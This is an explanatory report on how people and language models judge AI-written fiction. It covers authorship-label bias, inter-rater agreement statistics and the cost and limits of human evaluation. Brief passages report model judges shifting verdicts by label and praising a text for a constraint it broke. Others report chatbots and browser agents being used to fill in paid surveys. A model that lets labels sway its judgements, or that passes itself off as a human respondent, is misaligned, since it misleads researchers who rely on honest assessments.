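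The human label also named Queneau, so some readers may have favoured the text because its author was famous, not because he was human. Haverals and Martin tested model judges with plainer labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") and with a label crediting "an award-winning AI", and the bias stayed about the same. They didn't run these checks on human readers, so the human readers' 13.7-point bias may still partly reflect respect for Queneau.

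The shift among the 13 models was 34.3 points, two and a half times the shift among people, and every model was more biased than the people were. When 14 models judged one another's versions against Queneau's, the shift was 25.8 points, and swapping the labels reversed the choice in about a third of cases. The judges' reasons also changed with the label. For an exercise in Cockney dialect, model judges admired the heavy phonetic spelling in Wright's translation when they knew whose it was, but Claude Sonnet 4 called the same text "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labelled as AI writing.

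In one exercise, the text must avoid the letter "e", a rule that anyone can check. GPT-4's version broke it nine times. The model judges chose that version 29% of the time when it was correctly labelled and 64% of the time when it was labelled as human-written, and GPT-4o Mini praised it for leaving the letter out. People chose it less often under the human label (6 of 33, against 12 of 31), though chance could explain that difference. Haverals and Martin suspect that training on human preferences teaches models to defer to human work, but they did not test this. All the model judges date from mid-2025 or earlier.

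### Sixteen attempts to remove the penalty

For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024, looking for conditions that would shrink the effect. In nearly all of them, participants read a text by ChatGPT and were told either that an AI had written it or that a person had. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, so a text that would have scored 5.0 scored about 4.7. The supposed human author was usually "a participant in a prior study", so fame cannot explain the gap the way it might with Queneau.

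The three researchers did not start out with this conclusion. In a March 2023 paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, they had reported no meaningful effect on some kinds of writing. The later experiments changed the texts, the task and the description of the AI, and the study's *Online Appendix* records what happened each time:

| What the researchers changed | Effect on the penalty |
| --- | --- |
| First-person instead of third-person narration | Larger for enjoyment in one experiment, only a hint of this in the next |
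| Alien characters instead of human ones | Smaller in one experiment, not in the repeat |
| Judging objective quality instead of artistry | No clear change |
| First reading an article about AI's emotional or intellectual abilities | No clear change |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture | Larger in one experiment, no clear change in two repeats |
| Saying that a person wrote the text with AI's help | About the same penalty as for AI alone |

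The experiments with the aliens and the named AI show why repeats matter. With this many experiments, and several ratings in most of them, a few changes will seem to work by chance. If the researchers had stopped after the first experiment with a named AI, they could have reported that making an AI seem human backfires.

In the last experiment, the researchers replaced ChatGPT's texts with five stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022. Readers who believed an AI had written them rated the stories' appeal 0.39 points lower, and the drop was the same for readers who believed a person had used AI. The label therefore can't have lowered ratings merely by drawing attention to faults in ChatGPT's prose.

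Raj and colleagues think the AI label lowers ratings because it makes a text seem less authentic. The label had that effect in every experiment that measured authenticity, and once the researchers adjusted for it, the remaining penalty was not statistically significant. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the same people rated authenticity and appeal in one sitting. Someone who dislikes a story will probably mark it down on both.

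Labeling a story as AI-written can lower its ratings without making readers less willing to pay to finish it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed that Brown had written it, and half knew that ChatGPT had. The researchers then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus readers would give up, and how many minutes of typing work they would do, to see the ending. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, but the average bids in the two groups were both around 18 cents and differed by 0.2 cents. The groups also spent about the same time reading, though readers who saw the AI label were less likely to remember who had said a particular line.

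### How blind is a blind test?

When judges know whether a person or a machine wrote a text, their ratings reflect both the quality of the writing and their attitude to machines. The scriptwriters who tried Google DeepMind's app may have been reacting partly to its prose and partly to the fact that a machine wrote it. Researchers can't correct for this by adding 6.2% back, because the penalty varies so much between people. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, readers who said they valued human writing more marked the AI-labeled story down by half a standard deviation, while those who said they valued human and AI writing equally hardly marked it down.

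Hiding who wrote a text solves the problem only if judges can't work it out, and general readers mostly can't. In two follow-ups to the Villanova study, 905 people read stories by humans and machines and guessed which were which. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, according to The Beijing News (新京报). Random guessing would give 50%, so the 40% suggests that many readers shared a mistaken rule, perhaps that the better story must be the human's. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people judging news texts also did no better than chance. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people judging short justifications of moral and other choices beat chance but were right less than 75% of the time.

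Removing the label may not hide a text's source from expert judges, because some can recognize machine writing. Among the Villanova readers, knowing a lot about AI helped them identify machine-written text, but knowing a lot about fiction did not. Many editors and writing teachers now read a great deal of machine prose, and experienced chatbot users catch most model-written articles. Some judges in *Art or Artifice?* learned to recognize the models during the study.

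The Queneau figures give a rough estimate of how much judges' guesses about authorship could matter. A true label moved people's choices about 7 points away from GPT-4, and a false one moved them about 7 points towards it. Suppose judges in a blind test guess the author correctly 75% of the time, and their guesses sway them as much as a label would. The model then loses 7 points in three quarters of the choices and gains 7 in the rest, a net loss of 3.5 points. If they guess correctly 95% of the time, it loses 6.3.

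The MFA readers who judged imitations of famous authors chose the prompted models' excerpts for quality 23 points less often than an even split would give. If guessing that a machine wrote an excerpt shifted their choices by 6 or 7 points, that would explain less than a third of the gap. It could explain more if writers feel more strongly about machines than the public does, which seems likely because their livelihoods are at stake. The Villanova and Michigan experiments can't settle this because they recruited general readers online. The MFA readers' verdicts on the fine-tuned excerpts are probably more reliable, because fine-tuning presumably left fewer clues that a machine wrote them.

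After judges have scored the texts, researchers can ask them who they think wrote each one. The answers show how well the blinding worked, but they are hard to interpret. If readers tend to assume that the worse story is the machine's, the stories they attribute to a machine will have low scores even when suspicion did not affect the scoring. Researchers can avoid this problem with general readers by deliberately mislabelling who wrote the texts, but an expert who recognizes the model's style would not believe the labels.

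### Is the penalty a mistake?

Haverals and Martin call the label effect a bias, but they also describe a long argument in literary theory over whether readers should ignore the author. William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued in 1946 that an author's intentions are no guide to a work, and Roland Barthes announced "the death of the author" two decades later. Other theorists hold that readers always interpret a text partly through their assumptions about who wrote it and why. In a 1991 experiment by Raymond Gibbs and colleagues, which Haverals and Martin cite, people found the same metaphors more meaningful when they believed a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them.

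Marking a text down because a machine wrote it can be reasonable. If an essay begins "My mother died in March", a reader who learns that a model wrote it has learned that there was no mother, and the lower mark reflects that fact about the essay. An author's record is also evidence. A reader who knows that David Foster Wallace wrote a very long sentence has reason to think the length is deliberate and to read it again. Abel and Johnson compare the preference for human writing to the market for handmade goods, which sell for more than machine-made ones that work equally well.

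About 37% of Abel and Johnson's participants said they would pay more for human writing. Of these, 81% said it was more meaningful and 64% cared about writers' livelihoods. Their bids barely depended on the label, so the stated preference seems to have had little effect on what they did. But only a few cents were at stake, and the readers were already halfway through a story and may just have wanted to know how it ended. The result may not apply to choosing a novel or deciding whose career to support.

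Whether the effect is an error depends on what the judge was asked. Authorship has no bearing on whether a text avoids the letter "e", and little on whether it sounds Cockney, so a judge who answers these questions differently because of the label has made a mistake. But readers can reasonably enjoy a story more because they know that somebody meant it. Many of the Michigan experiments asked about both quality and enjoyment, and readers' answers to the two were closely correlated, so it is hard to say how much of the 6.2% is error.

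The penalty is easier to condemn when a text is wrongly labelled as AI-written. The *Writer's Digest* winners lost 0.39 points because of such a label, though they had presumably not used AI, and a novelist whom readers wrongly suspect of using it may lose about as much.

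## How far do judges agree, and is disagreement error?

Judges who read the same two unlabeled stories often pick different winners. Researchers need to know how often, because a 60% win rate can come from judges who mostly agreed or from judges who rarely did.

Counting matching verdicts isn't enough, since two people flipping coins would match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

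Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two judges each pick the model's text half the time and agree on 70 of 100 pairs. By chance, both would pick the model's text in about 25 pairs and the human's in another 25, so pₑ is 0.5 and κ = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. κ is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

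When Shaib and colleagues had copy-editors judge whether whole texts were slop, the three pairs of editors had kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Shaib and colleagues give as a reason that kappa can look low when one answer is rare. For example, if two judges each call 10 of 100 texts slop and agree on 88 of the 100, chance agreement is 82% and κ is only 0.33. But the editors called 36% of articles slop on average, and two judges with that rate would agree by chance only 54% of the time. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that rare answers distort less, was also low, at 0.07, 0.16 and 0.21, so the editors really did disagree. They agreed much more on which passages were at fault, since 64% to 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with another's.

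Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges, with missing ratings, and with numbered scales, where 3 against 4 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. The volunteers who rated 49,000-word books for Shetty and colleagues had an alpha of 0.17. The researchers attribute this to the subjective questions and the books' length, and note that 70% of ratings fell within one point of each other, with an average gap of 1.05 points. These figures are weak evidence of agreement, because two judges who ignored the books and gave 3s, 4s and 5s at random would be within a point of each other 78% of the time, with an average gap of 0.89.

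The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts, rather than from differences between judges or from chance. Researchers can calculate it for one judge or for a panel's average, and the panel's figure is higher. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five graduate students score 200 short Persian literary texts, often a single sentence each, from 1 to 3 on six qualities. For the average of all five students' scores, the correlation ranged from 0.395 for originality to 0.557 for elaboration. For one student's scores, it would be only about 0.12 to 0.20.

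### Experts, general readers and close contests

Chakrabarty and colleagues calculated kappa for both groups of readers who compared models' imitations of famous authors with those by MFA writers:

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MFA | Quality | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| MFA | Style | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| General | Quality | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| General | Style | 0.10 | 0.26 |

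With prompted models, two MFA readers would have agreed on quality about 77% of the time and two general readers about 55%.

The MFA readers agreed more on quality after fine-tuning, although their preference moved closer to an even split, with the model winning 58% of the time. This could happen if the readers mostly chose the same text in each pair, but the model won some pairs and lost others. The general readers chose the prompted models 57% of the time for a different reason: most of their pairs were close to a toss-up, with a slight lean towards the model.

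Agreement was lower still in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, where seven undergraduates compared stories by closely matched models, such as GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Alpha averaged 0.070, and pairs of readers agreed on 53.9% of choices. The average of five readers had an intraclass correlation of about 0.27, compared with 0.60 in an earlier study that used the same scale. That study included human stories from Reddit and many weak models from 2023, so some of its stories were plainly better than others. If models become more alike in quality, judges who read just as carefully will probably agree less.

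### Why narrower questions get better agreement

In the triplet study, where judges decided which of two stories was closer to a third, D K and Hatzel found 86% agreement, or a kappa of about 0.72 if the judges chose each option about equally often. The guidelines defined closeness for them, but a judge asked which story is better must first decide what matters, and one may choose for the plot and another for the prose.

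The high figure was due partly to the question and partly to the kinds of triplets judged. When both options came from models that had not written the reference story, agreement fell to between 73% and 76%, while in every other kind of triplet it was about 89% or more. The judges had the same guidelines throughout, but there was less difference to find in some triplets.

Annotators can also agree more on some questions than on others when judging the same texts. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), annotators compared generated texts meant to suit a particular author. Their agreement was 0.779 on which text had better content and 0.641 on which better matched the author's style, and it was low on a question about copy-editing. When the same annotators repeated the task a month later, their preferences also changed less on content than on style.

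Essay graders can agree well even on a broad question. In *ICLE++* (2026), two annotators scored essays against a rubric, and their agreement on overall quality was 0.755. On most individual traits, their scores differed by more than half a point for only 6 to 12% of essays. But a rubric doesn't guarantee agreement, since a definition of complexity, for example, is little help in choosing between two equally complex stories. The seven readers of psychological depth had a rubric and a training session, but their alpha ranged from 0.018 for narrative complexity to 0.186 for empathy.

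### How many judges does a study need?

Averaging several judges gives a steadier result than relying on one. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability R of an average of k judges from the reliability r of a single judge:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A value near 1 means that another panel of the same size and kind would produce almost the same averages. Solving the formula for k gives the number of judges a study needs:

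k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

Suppose the target is 0.8. The MFA readers' kappa for the quality of prompted models was 0.41. Using that as r gives k = (0.8 × 0.59) / (0.41 × 0.2) ≈ 5.8, or about six judges. The general readers' kappa for style was 0.10, which gives k = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.2) = 36. The figure for the readers of psychological depth was 0.07, which gives about 53.

When the MFA study's panels judged the quality of prompted models' writing, the formula gives a reliability of 0.68 for the three experts per pair and 0.63 for the roughly 20 general readers. The judgments of a three-expert panel were therefore about as repeatable as those of a panel of 20 general readers, though the two panels preferred different texts.

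The formula fits real panels fairly well. In *Better Together*, raters scored reports against US intelligence standards, and the average reliability was 0.498 for two raters, 0.608 for three and 0.897 for 15. From the two-rater figure, the formula predicts 0.60 for three and 0.88 for 15.

Treating kappa as the reliability of a single judge is an approximation, because the formula was designed for scores and kappa measures agreement on choices between categories. Kappa is close to single-judge reliability for simple choices between two texts, but the two differ more if some judges pick the model's text much more often than others do.

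The formula also assumes that judges' errors are unrelated. If all six MFA readers learned to dislike the same kind of sentence, a seventh from the same programs would probably dislike it too, and adding that reader would raise the reliability without removing the bias. High reliability means that similar judges would repeat the verdict, not that the verdict is right.

### Is there a right answer to average towards?

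Judges may disagree because each story has a level of quality that they perceive imperfectly, in which case averaging their ratings cancels their mistakes. They may also disagree because they want different things from a story, in which case an average mixes several accurate ratings into one that may suit nobody.

Psychologists who study creativity mostly follow Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique. Barbot and Kiekens (2026) describe it in *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories*. At least three experts independently rate every work in random order, usually from 1 to 7, and researchers average the ratings only if reliability exceeds 0.70. According to *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design*, Amabile also wants judges to rate the works against one another rather than against a fixed standard.

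The technique assumes that creativity has no absolute standard, so the best available measure is what knowledgeable people of the time agree on. In practice, though, researchers who use it still treat a lack of consensus as a failed measurement. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five expert judges rated haiku by undergraduates, and the intraclass correlation for their average was below 0.20, so the researchers dropped the ratings. That was sensible if they wanted one creativity score per student, but it also discarded any evidence that the experts valued different things in a haiku.

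By the same rule, researchers would have to discard the scores for the Persian texts and for psychological depth. The MFA readers' judgments of quality would narrowly miss the threshold for prompted models (0.68) and easily pass it for fine-tuned models (0.86).

High agreement doesn't show which qualities the judges were responding to. Barbot and Kiekens reused 411 short stories that three experienced raters had scored with high agreement, and word count correlated at 0.70 with creativity score. People with more ideas may have written more, or the raters may have shared a habit of rewarding length, and agreement could be equally high either way.

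Marco and colleagues think that averaging judges' ratings assumes a shared standard. They cite a compromise by Yuri Bizzoni and colleagues, who average only within groups of readers with similar social or professional backgrounds. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classified the reasons people disagreed about chatbots' answers. For creative writing, the disagreement often reflected personal taste.

### Telling taste from noise

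The study of psychological depth provides some good evidence that disagreement can reflect taste. One reader chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another 36.7%. Sixty random choices would rarely give a share outside 37% to 63%, so the first reader had a real preference that the second did not share.

Its other evidence is weaker. For six of the seven readers, the overall choice closely followed their answer on at least one quality, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.83. But the readers answered all the questions about a pair together, so a passing preference for one story could have influenced every answer. The paper also cites three pairs on which all seven agreed as a sign that the readers could recognize a clear difference. Seven people flipping coins would all agree on about one pair in 60, so three is not much more than chance would produce.

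*ARGUS* (2026) asked annotators whether online comments contained stories, then sorted the annotators into two groups by how often they agreed. Kappa rose from 0.40 overall to 0.50 in one group and 0.61 in the other, which *ARGUS* takes as proof of stable differences in perspective. However, sorting people by agreement raises agreement within groups even when their differences are partly random. A better test would sort annotators on one set of comments and measure their agreement on another.

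Asking the same person to rate the same thing twice is the most direct way to separate noise from taste. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, ratings of how dominant a face looked correlated at 0.62 with the same person's later ratings but at only 0.37 with other people's, so people were fairly inconsistent but also had lasting views of their own. For gender, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, so nearly all the stable judgement was shared. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* used the same logic and attributed 59% to 75% of the stable variation in how much people liked the voices to private taste.

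Such retests seem to be rare for fiction. The closest evidence is from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which ten people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the choices three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Two people with identical tastes who were this inconsistent would agree only 68% of the time. If fiction readers are similar, noise alone would produce 32 points of disagreement, and taste would account for the other 14 points, from 68% down to the 54% agreement on psychological depth. This is a rough guess from ten people doing a different task, but it suggests that noise could cause more of the disagreement than taste does.

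Narrower questions seem to make judges more consistent with themselves as well as with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored the similarity of pairs of responses out of five, then scored some of the pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning. With so few cases, these differences could be due to chance.

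### What each view implies for ranking models

Suppose readers choose model A's stories over model B's 60% of the time. If the disagreement is noise, every reader has a 60% chance of choosing A, so A is better for everyone and a larger panel will make that more certain. If the disagreement is taste, 60% of readers may always choose A and 40% always choose B, so giving everyone A would leave the second group with the model they like less.

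Kappa can't distinguish noise from taste here, because two different readers would agree 52% of the time in both cases. Asking each reader the same question twice would show the difference, since readers would repeat their own choice only 52% of the time in the noise case and always in the taste case.

If tastes differ, the ranking also depends on who is on the panel. In the MFA study, MFA readers chose the prompted models' excerpts for quality 27% of the time and general readers 57%. At those rates, a mixed panel would prefer the human writers if more than about 23% of its members were MFA readers, and the models if fewer were. Doubling the panel without changing the mix would make the result more certain but would not change it. Average ratings can be reliable even when individuals disagree. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the average beauty ratings of a set of images had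 a reliability of 0.976, while individuals' ratings correlated at only about 0.40 with other people's.

This problem doesn't arise for the fine-tuned models. Both groups preferred the models' excerpts for quality, so the models come out ahead in any mixture of the two groups, whether the disagreement within each group is noise or taste.

With three models, differences in taste can make a ranking impossible. If three equal groups of readers rank the models A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then two thirds of readers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Average scores would probably show a three-way tie, which looks like indifference even though every reader has a clear favorite.

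Some disagreement doesn't affect a ranking. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement between experts scoring product ideas, measured by alpha, was often near zero, partly because some marked more harshly than others. Harshness doesn't change the order if every judge scores every text, but otherwise a model can rank lower just because harsher judges scored its texts.

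Hirota and colleagues also compared the ideas that each expert placed above that expert's own median, which removes most of the effect of harshness. They concluded that experts agree better on which ideas are strong than on exact scores, but the evidence is mixed. They measured the overlap between two experts' lists as the number of ideas on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random halves of the ideas would have an overlap of about 0.33, and some of the reported overlaps were 0.33, 0.42 and 0.43. In those cases the experts seem to have disagreed about the ideas themselves, so correcting for harshness would not produce a shared ranking.

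## What does human judgement of writing cost, and why is it hard to scale?

Researchers have to find, brief and pay every judge they add to a study, and the price of one judgement varies more than fiftyfold. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, paid online raters $3 each to score eight very short stories on seven scales, which took about 20 minutes. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* earned $80 for two to two and a half hours of work on four stories. An older figure comes from Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), who hired English teachers in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* to check the work of cheaper online judges. The last column of the table divides each fee by the amount of work.

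| Study | Judges | Task | Fee | Cost of one judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Art or Artifice?* | Writing teachers, literary agents, MFA writers | 14 questions on each of four 1,400-word stories | $80 | $20 a story |
| Chakrabarty and Dhillon | MFA writers | Choosing the closer imitation in ten pairs, with the original alongside | $100 | $10 a pair |
| Chakrabarty and Dhillon | MFA writers | Choosing the better written of two excerpts, ten times | $75 | $7.50 a pair |
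| Shaib and colleagues | Copy-editors | Marking faults in an 871-word article, 10 to 15 minutes | $35 to $45 an hour | About $6 to $11 an article |
| Li and colleagues | Online raters | Seven scales for each of eight stories | $3 | 38 cents a story |
| Karpinska and colleagues | English teachers | Four scales for each of 400 stories of up to 150 words | $125 | 31 cents a story |

Most of the money in the expert studies pays for the time judges spend assessing texts rather than reading them. At 240 words a minute, a reasonable assumption for an adult reading silently, four stories of 1,400 words take about 23 minutes. The judges in *Art or Artifice?* therefore spent more than four fifths of the session on 56 questions, each needing a written reason. Marking the faults in a news article took the copy-editors three to four times as long as reading it would. The search answers they reviewed averaged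 55 words but took four to seven minutes each, roughly seven times as long per word as the articles. This may be because they had to understand each query and answer the same opening question however short the text was.

These studies cost modest amounts because they were small. The 36 sessions for *Art or Artifice?* cost $2,880, and eight experts who helped design the questions received $70 each. The copy-editors' marking cost roughly $2,800, not counting the meetings where they settled disagreements. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's expert judging cost about $12,600. Even the largest study tested only one short excerpt per author from each model.

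Human writing for comparison costs money too. The MFA writers received $75 for each of 150 excerpts, $11,250 in total, and could take as long as they liked. Li and colleagues paid each contributor $3.25 for about 20 minutes of planning, writing, reviewing or revising a story that passed from one stranger to the next. Human writing bought this cheaply is an easy baseline to beat. Raters gave these stories 4.35 out of 7 for creativity and gave stories that GPT-4 Turbo produced by the same steps 5.10.

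### A budget for ten models

Suppose a researcher wants to compare ten models with human writers on 100 prompts. Pairing each model's text with a human text gives 1,000 pairs. If three experts judge each pair at $7.50 per expert, the judging costs $22,500 for excerpts of up to 450 words. Judging style as well would add $30,000, and 100 human excerpts would add $7,500. Comparing the models with one another takes 45 pairs per prompt, or 4,500 in all, which would cost $101,250 to judge at the same rate.

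In the basic plan, each human excerpt appears in ten pairs, so an expert who sees it more than once may guess that the repeated text is the human one. Preventing this would take 30 different experts for each prompt's ten pairs, but the whole MFA panel had 28. The researcher could instead commission a new human excerpt for every pair, but that would raise the cost of the writing from $7,500 to $75,000.

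The books in the study by Shetty and colleagues average 49,000 words, which one person needs about 3.4 hours to read. Having three people read each of 1,000 such books once would take about 10,200 hours and cost $408,000 at $40 an hour, before they answered any questions. If marking faults in a book takes three to four times as long as reading it, as it did for news articles, the cost would be $1.2 million to $1.6 million.

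The human books would cost even more. Chakrabarty and colleagues, in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, put the median cost of fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words at $81, about 0.3% of what their MFA writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. That implies a fee of around $27,000. At the same rate per word, 100 new human books of 49,000 words would cost about $1.3 million. Using published novels would avoid that expense, but some judges would already have read them.

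Generating a book with a language model costs far less than paying someone to read it. Shetty and colleagues generated all 325 of their books for about $530, or $1.63 each, while paying one person $40 an hour to read one book costs about $136. Having three people read all 325 would have cost around $133,000. Unpaid volunteers judged passages from ten of the books.

### Few experts, and tired ones

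The supply of experts limits human evaluation even when there is money to pay them. The 28 MFA readers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study made about 51 judgements each on average. With the same number of readers, the 3,000 judgements in the ten-model budget would take about 107 each. Shaib and colleagues tried out five copy-editors and kept three, based on the quality of their marking and their availability. Karpinska and colleagues found their teachers through personal contacts, then repeated the experiment with certified teachers from a freelance site to show that others could do it. The second group reached similar verdicts but cost 40% more.

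Payment rules further limit who can serve as a judge. All the MFA experts lived in the United States. Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain that American tax rules require payments above certain amounts to be declared, and that their university's system could not pay people abroad who had no American taxpayer or Social Security number. Editors in Seoul, Paris or Istanbul without such a number therefore could not join the panel, although the writers being imitated included Han Kang, Annie Ernaux and Orhan Pamuk.

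Each additional language needs its own judges. *MultiGhostBench* (2026), which collects model-written books in several languages, had two fluent readers judge five passages from each book they assessed. This human evaluation was too small to support conclusions about individual languages. Repeating the $22,500 experiment in five languages would cost $112,500 and require five expert panels.

Judging is tiring, especially when the text is bad. The English teachers spent an average of 70 seconds on each human story and 87 seconds on each one by GPT-2, a 2019 model. They didn't know a machine had written the second set, and they tried to work out what the author meant by passages that made no sense. Two of the teachers later rescored the stories they had disagreed about most. In about a fifth of cases, one of them rejected their own earlier score and attributed it to an honest lapse.

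Judges who take breaks get less tired, but they also forget more of what they have read. The judges in *Art or Artifice?* could take breaks, but the researchers encouraged them to finish within 24 hours so that they would remember all four stories when ranking them. This is harder with books. Two books of 49,000 words each take nearly seven hours to read, so a judge who reads both in one day will be tired by the end, but may remember little of the first after spreading the reading over a week.

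### Crowd workers who did not read

Researchers have long tried to avoid these limits by hiring many people online for small sums, often through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short paid tasks. In 2021, when models were much weaker than today's, Karpinska and colleagues tested how well this worked for stories. They asked workers to score passages of up to 150 words for grammar, coherence, relevance to a prompt and likability.

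Many workers can't have read the stories they rated. Reading 150 words takes nearly 40 seconds, before any scoring, so the researchers removed everyone whose median time was below that. This removed about 42% of the ratings on average, and 72% in the worst experiment. Amazon's timer overstated reading times because it kept running while a worker had several tasks open. It recorded an average of six minutes per story for one worker whose median was 13 seconds.

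The results also changed from day to day. Different groups of workers scored the same human stories on three days, and their average relevance scores were 3.71, 3.71 and 3.46 out of 5. GPT-2's stories scored 3.44. A researcher who used only the third day's scores would have concluded that GPT-2 kept to the prompt as well as people did. The teachers gave the human stories 3.82 for relevance and GPT-2's 2.54.

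Cheaper judges may not save money. Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 from Mechanical Turk workers and $187.50 from the teachers. If 42% of the workers' ratings are useless, the usable ones cost about 41 cents each, compared with 31 cents for each of the teachers' ratings.

Workers' judgements improved a great deal when they scored a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side. They then rated GPT-2 clearly lower on coherence, relevance and likability. This also cost slightly less, at 35 cents for the two stories instead of 20 cents each. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a consistent standard, but most workers scored only one or two. Having a human story for comparison probably made up for some of that missing practice.

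Side-by-side tasks don't solve every problem. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites evidence that Mechanical Turk workers judge a text more by its form than by its content. This weakness matters more now that models nearly always write fluent sentences.

### Judges and writers who use chatbots

A worker who doesn't want to read can now give the task to a chatbot, and the answer will look careful. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports on a short paid survey about drones, run in July and August 2025, that recorded respondents' typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. Xu and Malkin suspected chatbot use in under 10% of responses on Prolific, a recruitment site that many academic studies use, and in over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases, and people may be more tempted to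 use a chatbot for a survey that asks for written answers than for a choice between two stories.

If even a small share of judges use a chatbot to choose, a study can show a preference that human readers don't have. Suppose readers have no preference between a model's stories and people's, but a tenth of the panel pass each pair to a chatbot that always picks the model's. The model then wins 55% of the time, which would look like a real preference in a study with 1,000 judgements. If four fifths of the panel did this, the model would win 90% of the time.

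The same problem affects the human writing. Li and colleagues told their contributors not to use AI, blocked pasting, logged keystrokes and asked people afterwards what they had done. They still had to drop 40 of 467 stories. Some contributors admitted to using AI, and some text appeared without any typing. Several people in unrelated groups wrote about a dragon and a world without pain, which had nothing to do with the prompt. The researchers suspected a shared outside source. Each suspect contribution also spoiled the later versions others had built on it. If such text gets through, a study ends up comparing one model's writing with another's and reporting that models write as well as people.

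For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed came from chatbots. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, who may have run more studies or be better at noticing. Most of the 44 had expected this, but six kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to answer parts of this survey.

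The usual precautions against annotators using AI have drawbacks. The most common is a warning not to use it, which may give people the idea. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific respondents not to use AI, they found no sign of AI use, but the baseline rate was so low that the drop could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the quality of the answers. Requiring a written reason for each choice, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did, makes the task longer and more expensive.

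Software that operates a web browser by itself could make the problem worse. Nobody in the 2025 survey appeared to use it, as it was not yet widely available. Xu and Malkin later tried three such agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity. The agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer, but their developers could change this behavior.

### Models change before studies finish

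Human studies are slow. The 36 sessions for *Art or Artifice?* took three weeks, not counting the time needed to design the questions, produce the stories, recruit the judges and go through peer review. Researchers have to choose the models at the beginning, so newer ones can be released before the results are published. Chakrabarty and Dhillon used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and presented their results at a conference in April 2026, 20 months later. Xu and Malkin note that every major developer released new models between the end of their data collection and the end of their analysis.

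| Study | Year | Most advanced models that people judged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Art or Artifice?* | 2023 | GPT-4, Claude 1.3 |
| *Pron vs Prompt* | 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| *Can AI writing be salvaged?* | 2024 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B |
| Chakrabarty and Dhillon | 2026 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Shetty and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
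| Li and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-4 Turbo |

None of these studies includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the models at the top of Epoch AI's benchmark index in November 2026. Recent papers can also use older models. Li and colleagues used Grok 4.6 to analyse how the stories changed between drafts, but they generated the stories with GPT-4 Turbo, the model that had competed against Patricio Pron. Using the older model may have made their results easier to compare with earlier experiments, but the scores are weak evidence of what a person would get from a chatbot today.

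Retesting short excerpts is cheap in principle. Testing one new model on 100 prompts produces 100 pairs, which three experts can judge for $2,250. But if the new model does better with a new panel, the researcher can't tell whether the writing improved or the judges were more lenient. To find out, the same experts would have to return, or the new ones would have to judge some of the old pairs as well. Epoch AI managed two rounds in consecutive months by using its own staff as judges, but few laboratories have expert fiction writers on staff who could do this.

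Some findings go out of date more slowly than others. Xu and Malkin argue that what they learned about how people use chatbots will outlast the particular models. Similarly, evidence that MFA readers value a distinctive voice, or that crowd workers skim, doesn't depend much on which model wrote the text. A model's win rate, usually the figure people quote, does depend on the model.

### What cheaper designs give up

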